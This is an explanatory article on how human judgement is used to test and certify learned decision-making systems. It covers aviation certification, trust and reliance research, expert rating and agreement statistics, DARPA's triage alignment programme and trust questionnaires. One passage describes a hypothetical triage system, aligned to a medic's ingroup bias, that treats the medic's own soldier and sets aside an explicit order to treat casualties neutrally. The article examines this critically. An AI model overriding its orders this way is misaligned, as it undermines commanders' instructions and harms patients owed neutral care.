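# Human-centred evaluation of autonomous systems: how human judgement enters the testing and certification of learned decision-makers

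## Why are people needed to test a system that makes its own decisions?

Human-centred evaluation uses people's judgement and behaviour as evidence about an automated system. Today it mainly concerns learned decision-makers, systems whose choices come from a model trained on data rather than from hand-written rules. Some are autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each action, as a driverless car does. Others are decision-support systems, which make recommendations but leave the final decision to a person, as when software suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. In regulated fields, a learned decision-maker usually needs certification before it goes into service. This is a formal finding, by an authority or a body acting for it, that the system meets set requirements. Loosely, the term also covers type approval for cars and market clearance for medical devices.

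People such as test pilots have long taken part in testing. They have a larger role in testing learned systems, because the older way of showing that software is safe does not work well for these systems.

### Where tracing to requirements breaks down

DO-178C, the governing standard for airborne software, is the clearest example of the older way. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the standard as working by tracing. For software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, the trace links system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. Every requirement must trace to code and test cases, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

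*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified this way. That record is strong but probably narrow, because tracing shows that the code meets its requirements, and code that correctly implements a badly chosen requirement would pass.

Training a learned system adjusts the numerical weights of a network until its outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes the low-level requirements that would link those weights to the top-level requirement. The designer can state the top-level requirement ("find the runway in the camera image") and can inspect the thousands of weights, which do basic arithmetic, but cannot derive the weights from the requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) states that "those links are broken". The European Union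 Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities much the same, writing that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level, and that it cannot be separated from the data behind it.

An older document, the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, lists more mismatches. Existing practice calls for repeatable results and comprehensive testing over typical input ranges, and it has no provisions for training data. Repeatability is probably the least serious problem. Once training stops, a network generally gives the same output for the same input, and the Roadmap treats such "learned" systems as fixed and deterministic. It leaves "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, largely to research. Language models are a partial exception because they often generate words by sampling.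 The range of inputs is a harder problem. A camera can produce more distinct images than anyone could test, and without a written rule it is hard to argue that results on the tested images apply to the rest.

Sometimes even the top-level requirement is hard to write precisely. The UK Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Human drivers learn what "cutting in" means from instructors and other drivers, but the rule gives no number that defines it for a machine. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) points out that conventional processes assume that requirements are fixed and that engineers can state them completely before operation. For cars, timing is a further difficulty. *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (Kusnirakova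 and Buhnova, 2023) describes a certificate based on a finite set of predefined tests and on the vehicle's state at one moment, typically its production. Only seven of the standards reviewed in that paper had measures for later software updates.

The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned systems because they specify results: the equipment must perform its intended function, and its failures must have acceptable consequences. However, more of the evidence must come from observing how the system performs across its operational domain, the conditions in which it is designed and approved to work. People must then decide which of its decisions were good, how good is good enough, and what happens when it is wrong.

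### Five roles for people

A human evaluator is any person whose judgement or behaviour serves as evidence about a system. Evaluators can play five roles, each used to answer a different question.

People are needed to judge whether a system's decisions were good. Where nothing else settles that, their verdict becomes the ground truth, the answer that scorers count as correct. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. The model was built into the patient record and commented on the work of clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to the system's high-severity alerts and rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

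The same trial studied the clinical officers as users of the system. They followed its advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 reviewed cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A panel could not have worked out how people would use the system, or what would result, by reading the advice.

Testers can also compare the system with a person. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, describe a 2019 study of skin lesions in which a learned classifier was more accurate than clinicians on images like those in its training data, but its performance dropped significantly on other images. A regulator can use such a comparison to judge whether the system is at least as good as the person who would otherwise do the job, but only for the kind of material tested.

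The fourth role is supervisor or fallback, someone who watches a system that is in charge and takes over when it fails. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. A test has to find out whether the person will notice a failure in time and be able to recover. For cars, one project that Preston and colleagues reviewed trained a network to predict how drivers busy with something else would take back control, including how fast they would react.

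The last role is that of the assessor, who decides whether the evidence is enough to sign the approval. Under the FAA's approach, the designer is responsible for demonstrating that the system is acceptable, and the assessor judges whether the demonstration succeeds. EASA suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, such as what the system should not be used for and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. Assessors mostly review reports about the system rather than grade its decisions one by one, so they depend heavily on how well people in the other roles did their work.

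### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

How users and supervisors behave depends partly on what they think of the system. Research on this usually starts from Lee and See's 2004 review, which defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the person's behaviour, such as following the system's advice or leaving it in charge.

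Lee and See defined trust as an attitude after comparing rival definitions. The most widely used definition at the time treated trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention, and some others treated it as the risky state that results from acting. Lee and See placed these in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They kept the steps separate because workload and self-confidence also affect whether someone uses automation, so an investigator who infers trust from behaviour may mistake a busy operator for a trusting one.

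Suppose an operator in a food plant can run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The operator trusts the controller, but a disturbance develops too fast for anyone to set it up, so the operator runs the pump by hand. This is trust without reliance. A month later, after a run of faults, the operator no longer trusts the controller. Three alarms then go off at once, and the operator is too busy to run the pump by hand, so it stays on automatic. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this second situation "reliance without trust".

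Experiments also show a gap between people's trust in a system and their reliance on it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2003 study in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. The paper also describes two studies of whether explaining a system's output raises trust. One measured trust as the share of cases in which people went along with the system, and found an increase. The other used a questionnaire and found no effect. These results may not conflict, since only the questionnaire measured an attitude.

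Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in machines. They argue that to trust is to accept that someone could betray you, and that because a machine cannot betray anyone, people can only rely on it. Lee and See granted that automation has no intentions of its own, but replied that it embodies those of its designers and that people respond to it socially anyway. The FAA also avoids speaking of trust in AI in its roadmap, on the ground that treating software as a person blurs who is responsible for it. For testing, the choice of word matters little, because people hold attitudes towards these systems that a questionnaire can record under any name.

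Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, regardless of how people feel about it. Lee and See treated it as the automation's capability. Chance and colleagues also include security, accountability and ethics, and want trustworthiness assessed objectively against standards. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, trust that falls short of it distrust, and trust that matches it calibrated.

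Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which differs from calibrated trust. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Suppose a system gives correct advice in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the user's trust matches that accuracy exactly. A user who always follows the advice accepts all ten errors. A user who overrules ten cases at random does worse on average, because nine of the ten rejected answers will have been right, and reliance is appropriate in only 82 cases. Getting above 90 takes some ability to tell good advice from bad in individual cases, which an overall impression of the system does not provide. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same distinction between trust as a broad impression and reliance as discrimination between cases.

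### Testing the system alone and with its users

An evaluator can test a system without users, by giving it cases and comparing its outputs with the ground truth, or with users, by scoring the decision that person and system reach together. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did both with the same ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. When given the scenarios directly, three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

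The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Some consulted one of the three models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. People who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action and significantly better at naming conditions.

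The transcripts show that accuracy was lost both when users described the scenario to the models and when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%. A test of the model alone leaves out both steps, because the tester gives the model the full scenario and scores the model's own answer.

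More elaborate tests without people did not predict the failure either. In several cases, models scored above 80% on exam questions matched to scenarios in which users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model acting as the patient, results improved and correlated only weakly with those of real people. All three models date from 2024, and the participants were imagining symptoms they did not have. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but finding out would require another test with users.

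Professional training does not solve the problem. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the system and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the system, but the difference was not statistically significant. Officers who had the system wrote better notes and treatment plans. But the panel found their decisions to follow or set aside its advice clinically unjustified in 71.6% of the reviewed cases. The same panel had rated much of that advice safe, so the officers seem to have relied on it too little.

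An autonomous system may have no user who consults it, but it still works among people. An autonomous ship, for instance, depends on port, docking and maintenance services, and hazards can arise in its interactions with them even if its own functions work well. Preston and colleagues looked at 22 safety projects on AI, robots and autonomous technology and found that only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, had applied a method for understanding the wider work setting.

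Tests of the system alone are still needed because trials with users are slow and poorly suited to studying rare events. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients, and later simulations indicated that detecting modest differences in events such as death or hospital admission could take more than 100,000 patients. Testers can run a model on that many stored cases without putting a patient at risk.

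## How do experts judge a system's decisions, especially when they disagree on the right answer?

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a system's decision was good from a later result, such as a biopsy that shows whether a mole was cancerous. When there is no such result, they often run an expert-rating study, in which people who know the field score decisions against written criteria.

### An expert-rating study from start to finish

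Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, compared a language-model system with 17 practising audiologists, specialists in hearing loss. The cases came from published teaching collections, and each had a known diagnosis and a recommended treatment. The researchers used 73 cases to develop the system and 60 others, half in English and half in Chinese, for the comparison. Connection failures eliminated two of these, leaving 58. In each case, the system and one of the audiologists separately interviewed the same simulated patient, played by another language model, so neither side had easier cases.

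The choice of cases limits what a study can show. Teaching collections contain cases chosen to illustrate something, so results on them may not carry over to an ordinary clinic. Other studies deliberately use difficult cases. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from the driverless-car company Waymo, concentrates on rare and challenging traffic situations because routine driving would reveal little difference between good and bad systems.

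Li and colleagues used four audiologists and had two of them score each consultation independently. Waymo trained its raters, who scored possible paths for a car from 0 to 10 on five dimensions, including reaction time. The raters started each path at 10 points and deducted some for each fault. Because they all used the same starting point and deductions, one rater's 7 should mean roughly the same as another's.

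Even so, trained raters' scores can fail to reflect danger. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) compared Waymo's human ratings with labels showing whether a planned path was more dangerous than an expert driver's. The ratings did not track this added danger reliably, partly because they were noisy. They did worse than a measure of how far the planned path strayed from the expert's, which was itself a limited guide. Judges in a safety study should probably answer a direct question about danger rather than give an overall score.

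The written criteria are called a rubric. The audiology study's rubric had 21 items: five on taking the patient's history and reasoning about it, six on communication, and ten on diagnosis and management, of which seven were yes-or-no questions about safety. Narrow items tend to give steadier results than broad ones. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two different actors played the patient in each of ten scenarios, and the researchers checked whether physicians and two AI systems ranked in the same order both times. Rankings based on detailed, case-specific items were more reproducible than several of those based on general impressions.

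Detailed items can still be badly written. A criterion such as "asks about chest pain and advises calling an ambulance" leaves the judge with no correct mark for a system that did only one of the two. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that 29.6% of the criteria in one medical benchmark bundled several points in this way, and that 65.4% were too rigid or did not fit their purpose. A language model flagged these criteria, so the figures depend on its judgement, but they suggest that a rubric needs testing before anyone treats its scores as ground truth.

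A rubric also loses some of its value once developers have trained a system on it. After each of the audiology system's practice consultations, a model scored the transcript on the same 21 items that the human judges later used, and turned the lessons into rules for the next attempt. The final system had 19 of these rules. Its higher scores therefore partly reflect how well it learned the rubric. One of its largest leads, 1.92 points on a five-point scale, was on an item about written plans and helping patients to act on advice. Software can easily do this every time, while an audiologist may do it only when a patient seems to need it.

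Before the judges saw the transcripts, the researchers removed anything that identified the source. This step, called blinding, prevents judges from marking advice up or down because they know a machine wrote it. Blinding is rarely complete, because language models have a recognisable style from which an experienced reader may guess the source. Researchers can test the blinding by asking judges to name the source of each transcript and seeing whether they do better than chance.

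The last step is to combine the scores. Li and colleagues averaged the two judges' marks for each consultation, then averaged the three groups of graded items into one composite. The system averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the audiologists 2.96, and the system scored higher in all 58 cases. The composite left out the seven safety questions. This did not favour the system, which passed an average of 6.46 of them, against 5.39 for the audiologists. But a system that explained everything well and occasionally recommended something dangerous could still have a high composite score, so safety failures need to be counted separately.

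### What human testers add to automatic scoring

Some systems need far more tests than experts could grade. A ship's collision-avoidance system must handle a vast number of combinations of vessels, courses, speeds and weather, so developers test it in simulation and score the results with software. In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2025), Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues considered what this leaves for human testers to do. They work at DNV, a Norwegian company that checks ships against safety standards.

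In one test set-up, a program generates traffic situations and a simulator runs the navigation system through them. An evaluation program scores each run against the international collision regulations, and a search program uses the scores to create more situations like those the system handled badly.

The difficulty comes from the regulations, which call for "safe speed", action in "ample time" and "good seamanship", terms their drafters kept flexible so that the rules would fit many situations. Researchers have translated parts of the rules into formal logic or penalty points, but Vasanthan and colleagues consider the vaguer terms still hard to define precisely. Suppose a ship turns late but clears another vessel by the required distance. A program that checks distance will pass the manoeuvre, but an experienced navigator may notice that the other crew could not have known what the ship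 intended and might have turned the wrong way.

Human testers can also add situations based on past accidents or on weaknesses they have already seen, and can examine individual runs closely. The search program looks for more of whatever the evaluation program marks as bad, so it will not target a kind of fault that the evaluation program cannot detect. Testers who review only the failed runs would miss such faults too, so at least some of their spot checks should be on runs that passed.

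Vasanthan and colleagues argue from professional experience and earlier research, and did not run an experiment. It is an open question how many faults testers catch this way and whether two testers would agree on what good seamanship required.

### How closely do judges agree?

Expert judges often disagree. For *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians graded the output of AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. They gave exactly the same mark, on a scale from one to six, 48.7% of the time. They agreed 90.0% of the time on whether a tool avoided medical jargon, but 25.0% of the time on whether its diagnosis was accurate.

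An agreement rate means little without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. The two clinicians were within one point of each other 88.8% of the time, but two people picking marks at random would be within one point 44% of the time, or 78% if both used only the top three marks.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance when two judges sort items into categories. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

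κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two judges review the same 100 decisions, each accepts 90, and their verdicts match on 90.

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

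If each judge had accepted 90% of decisions at random, both would have accepted 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them and both would have rejected 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This low figure reflects a real problem, because at least one judge rejected 15 of the decisions but both rejected only five. The judges mostly disagree about which decisions are bad, which matters if the purpose of the study is to find them.

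Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If each judge had accepted 50 decisions and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. A low kappa can mean that the sample contained few bad decisions, so a study that reports kappa should also give the table of verdicts. A high kappa does not show that the judges are right, since they may make the same mistake.

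When judges give marks on a scale, researchers often measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the things marked rather than from the judges. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three clinicians rated each piece of diabetes advice without knowing whether a chatbot or a clinician had written it. For a single clinician's marks, the intraclass correlation was 0.324 on empathy and 0.087 on clinical accuracy. Averaging the three clinicians' marks raised these to 0.590 and 0.223.

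If one judge's reliability is r, the standard formula gives the average of k judges a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would therefore take about nine clinicians for empathy and about 42 for clinical accuracy. Reliability for accuracy may be so low partly because the answers were all about equally accurate, which would leave little real difference to detect. Either way, one clinician's mark for accuracy in that study is very weak evidence of how one answer compares with another.

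Harsh or lenient judges explained little of the disagreement among physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The study analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who had each decided whether a chatbot's response met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Which physician was judging explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so choosing stricter or more typical judges would have barely reduced it. Most of the variation, 81.8%, came from how particular physicians reacted to particular cases, rather than from the physician or the criterion alone.

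Better-written cases might reduce disagreement a little. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, but explained only about 3% of the variation. Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

### Battlefield triage and the alignment score

Experts may also disagree because they have different priorities. A medic with several casualties and few supplies has to choose whom to treat first, and experienced medics choose differently. In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the In the Moment programme for such decisions. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), sought systems that could eventually make them with no person involved. DARPA noted that the usual way of testing these systems would not work because there was no ground truth to score them against.

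DARPA instead asked whether a system decides as a trusted person would. Its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) compares this to medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ or a tumour ends. Imaging researchers compare a computer-drawn boundary with the range of boundaries that experts draw. If it falls within that range, they call the computer's performance comparable to a human's.

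For triage, the programme describes people by attributes, which are tendencies that shape a decision apart from medical skill. There is no fixed list. The team that evaluates the programme, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, worked with four:

- Merit focus is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
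- Affiliation focus is how far a medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety is how far medics put their own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay is how far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found.

To measure an attribute, researchers give a medic a series of written scenarios, each with a forced choice. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents an early set of these scenarios. The researcher who wrote each scenario labelled its choices as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher checked the labels. The method therefore still depends on expert judgement, because someone has to decide in advance which choice shows, for example, a strong merit focus, even though nobody has to decide which choice is right.

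A system can then aim for a particular level of an attribute. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues describe one such system, built by the software company Kitware, in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*. A language model rates each option from 0 to 100 on the attribute, and the system uses simple arithmetic to pick the option rated closest to the target.

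The alignment score measures how well the system's choices match the target. In the simplest version, it is one minus the gap between the average attribute value of the system's choices and the target value, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the target is 0.9 and the system's choices average 0.7, the score is 0.8.

Averages lose information, however, because a medic who always takes a middle course and one who swings between extremes can have the same average. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, found that when they used single numbers as targets, scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 even for systems designed to match perfectly. They switched to comparing the whole spread of a person's choices with the system's, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure compares each spread with the average of the two. It is 0 when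 the spreads are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 when they do not overlap. If a medic favours saving the larger number in 80% of cases and the system does so in 20%, the divergence is about 0.28.

This approach needs a lot of data from each person. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 choices, but they had about 12 per attribute in one study and cut the scenarios to six in the next. They used a statistical technique to compensate, but it cannot fully make up for the missing answers.

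### Do medics trust a system that decides as they do?

DARPA (2023) gave the evaluation to a separate contractor, CACI, so the companies that built the systems would not grade their own work. In the basic experiment, medics first respond to scenarios that measure their attributes. They then see decisions by several unnamed decision-makers: an aligned system set to match the medic's own profile, a misaligned system set to a very different profile, and a baseline system with no target profile. Finally, the medics rate how much they trust each one or choose which they would hand decisions to. Under DARPA's plan, medics would not be told whether they were judging a machine or a person.

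In an early study of 32 military and civilian medical staff, Cohn and colleagues found that alignment did not significantly predict trust. They then added a standard score for the severity of each casualty's injuries to the scenarios and ran a second study. This time alignment predicted trust for one attribute, a preference for saving the most lives, but not clearly for another, a preference for patients likely to recover well. When the team recalculated the second study's alignment scores by a new method, alignment predicted trust for both attributes.

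The new method may well be better, since it uses more people's answers to the same questions. But researchers who try a second method after a disappointing first result are more likely to find an effect by chance, and only new data can rule that out.

McVay and colleagues provide more independent evidence, because they used different attributes and 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Alignment correlated with trust ratings at .22 when the systems were aligned on one attribute and .23 when they were aligned on several at once, and both correlations were statistically significant. In forced choices between the aligned system and the baseline, participants chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The attribute scores also predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients, which suggests that the written scenarios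 measure something real.

DARPA originally wanted medics to prefer the aligned system 85% of the time by the programme's second phase, and the evaluation reached that level. DARPA also wanted an intraclass correlation between alignment and trust of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. The evaluation team's figures of 0.22 and 0.23 fall short of both targets, although they are a slightly different statistic.

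Alignment has a weak correlation with trust (.23, or about 5% of the variation in trust ratings), yet medics strongly prefer the aligned system. Both results are probably possible because the correlation is affected by how generously each medic rates, while a preference only compares the two systems for the same medic. Suppose some medics rate everything high and others rate everything low, so that their personal averages have a standard deviation of one point. Suppose also that every medic rates the aligned system exactly half a point above the baseline. If a researcher pools all the ratings, the correlation between alignment and trust is only about .24, because half a point is small compared with the differences between medics. Every medic would still choose the aligned system over the baseline.

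In a forced choice, the same medic compares both systems, so the medic's general generosity cancels out. The choice records only which system the medic preferred, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Differences between medics would explain less of the gap if the evaluation team had already adjusted for them when calculating the correlation.

Research on a different task also suggests that comparisons within one person are more sensitive. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), a one-point rise above a person's own average trust was associated with about 15 times higher odds of choosing a stronger degree of delegation. Participants only stated what they would delegate and did not face the consequences, and what such trust ratings measure is a separate question.

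The 85% figure also doesn't measure whether medics would delegate at all, because even a medic who would never hand triage to a machine had to pick one of the two systems. DARPA's plan also included decisions by a human professional as a comparison. That could show whether medics would rather delegate to a person, but the 85% covers only the choice between the aligned system and the baseline.

A pilot study with civilians found a similarly modest link between alignment and trust. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 people with no medical training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through the online work platform MTurk. Participants made triage choices and then rated their trust in an artificial decision-maker that had faced similar cases. The alignment score was 1 if the decision-maker had made the same choice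 as the participant and 0 if it had made the opposite one. The score's correlation with trust was .15 in the Reddit group and .22 in the MTurk group. In a fuller analysis, a matching choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87.

These correlations may be somewhat inflated because the trust survey included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own, and people would agree with those more often after seeing a matching choice. Smith and colleagues also tested whether explanations raised trust. They concluded that explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the system, but that pattern was not statistically significant.

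British researchers have also tried the method. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes trials held in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Researchers measured the medics' attributes, including merit focus and affiliation focus, in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics then reviewed decisions by what seemed to be a lead medic and decided whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI, either aligned or misaligned with them. Dstl gave no results.

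### Does willingness to delegate show that a decision is good?

A medic may prefer a system because it shares the medic's bias. In an example from Adams and colleagues, an army medic has orders to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. Patient A, a soldier from the medic's own unit, has substantial internal injuries. Patient B, an enemy, has a severe puncture wound in the thigh. The baseline system treats B and cites the rules. A system aligned to a high level of "ingroup bias" treats A, giving A's closer group affiliation as its reason.

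Ingroup bias has almost the same definition as the evaluation team's affiliation focus. Treating A first might be defensible on medical grounds, since internal injuries can kill quickly, but the aligned system did not choose A for that reason. A medic who favours their own unit would have a high alignment score with this system and, if the evaluation results hold, would probably prefer it to the baseline. That would count as a success in the experiment, even though the system had set aside an explicit order. The alignment score would not reveal the problem, because it measures only how close the system is to a given person, so a system matched to a biased medic can score 1 just as one matched to a fair medic can.

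The programme replies that these decisions have no single right answer. Matt Turek, who managed the programme when it began, said that conventional evaluation "implicitly requires human agreement", which is missing in triage. He also argued that developers could not build one fixed set of values into a military system, because commanders' intentions change with the situation. DARPA does not intend attributes to replace skill. Its *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes attributes as what shapes an expert's decision apart from competence, and the agency says it is not interested here in tasks with a clear right or wrong answer.

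The reply is convincing for some choices, such as whether to search for more casualties or stay with the ones already found. Experienced medics may reasonably differ on this, and a test that marked either answer wrong would be arbitrary. The reply is less convincing for the example above, where an order already specifies how to treat the two patients.

Some answers can be wrong even when there is no single right one. Radiologists may draw the edge of a tumour differently, but a boundary around the wrong organ would fall outside all their outlines. Comparing a system with a group of experts gives some protection against such errors, but aligning it with one individual removes that protection unless someone first checks that the individual's choices fall within the group's range. DARPA's plan assumed that the individual would belong to the trusted group or resemble it.

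Disagreement among experts is also weak evidence that no right answer exists. Physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's study disagreed more when information was missing, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. Similarly, Cohn and colleagues reported that participants in the 32-person triage study often found the scenarios too unclear to apply their own strategies with confidence, so the team added injury scores. Some apparent disagreements about values may disappear when everyone has the same facts.

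A system can share a medic's values and still be incompetent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate should weigh how far the system shares their values against how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. The triage experiments mainly varied the systems' values. DARPA deliberately left out perception, so the systems received descriptions of the casualties instead of examining them. In the field, a system with the same priorities as the medic could still treat the wrong patient if it misjudged who was bleeding most.

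## What do trust questionnaires measure, and do they predict behaviour?

The triage researchers asked medics how much they trusted each decision-maker and used the answers as evidence. Most other researchers also use questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI do so. Asking people makes sense if trust is an attitude, but evaluators usually want to know what people will do with a system. A questionnaire helps with that only if attitudes predict behaviour.

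### The standard scale and its successors

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) introduced the most widely used trust questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force. A journal version followed in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". To get a single score, a researcher subtracts each distrust answer from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all 12 answers.

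The evidence behind the scale is weak. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, point out that the scale's developers tested single words rather than statements. The developers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. The word groups behind the scale also seem to match those for trust between people.

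Later researchers have made both longer and shorter scales. Körber's 2019 scale, which appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has 19 statements about several beliefs, including "The system works reliably", "The developers are trustworthy" and "I already know similar systems". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cut the 12 statements to three, for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly. People rate how confident they are in the system, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it.

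### Reliability and validity

A scale is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers usually check reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to different questions agree. Its simplest form is the earlier formula for averaging judges, with questions in place of judges and the average correlation between answers in place of one judge's reliability.

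*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports an alpha of about 0.94 for the 12-statement scale and 0.97 for the three-statement one. By this formula, the average correlation between answers is about .57 on the long scale and .92 on the short one. People therefore gave almost the same answer to all three short-scale statements, which are close to synonyms. The higher alpha does not make the short scale a better measure of trust, and a single question might work nearly as well as all three.

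Validity is harder to show. One test is whether scores differ between good and bad systems. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail. The faulty car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian, and the faulty chatbot said the sky was brown. Average ratings on the seven trust statements were 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the faulty one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the faulty one. Scores differed as expected, but the test was easy because few real systems differ so plainly.

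Researchers can also test whether the statements measure one attitude or several. The scale's developers treated trust and distrust as opposites because the two correlated at about −.95 in their data. In the video experiment, the correlation was only −.70, and a statistical model with two attitudes fitted the answers better than a model with one. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately.

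A single score can hide the difference. In this invented example, two people have the same overall score for a chatbot:

| | Average on trust statements | Average on distrust statements | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user with no firm opinion | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Regular user who has seen it do well and badly | 5.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A regular user may trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references, which could be sensible. A new user has little basis for either attitude.

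The two attitudes could also be an artefact of wording, since people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found the same two groups of statements but still used the overall average, partly because alpha was high. This is a weak reason, because two related attitudes can produce a high alpha. Reporting both scores seems safer and requires no extra questions.

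### Why there is no pass mark

If a manufacturer reported that test drivers gave its car an average trust score of 5.2 out of 7, a regulator could do little with that number.

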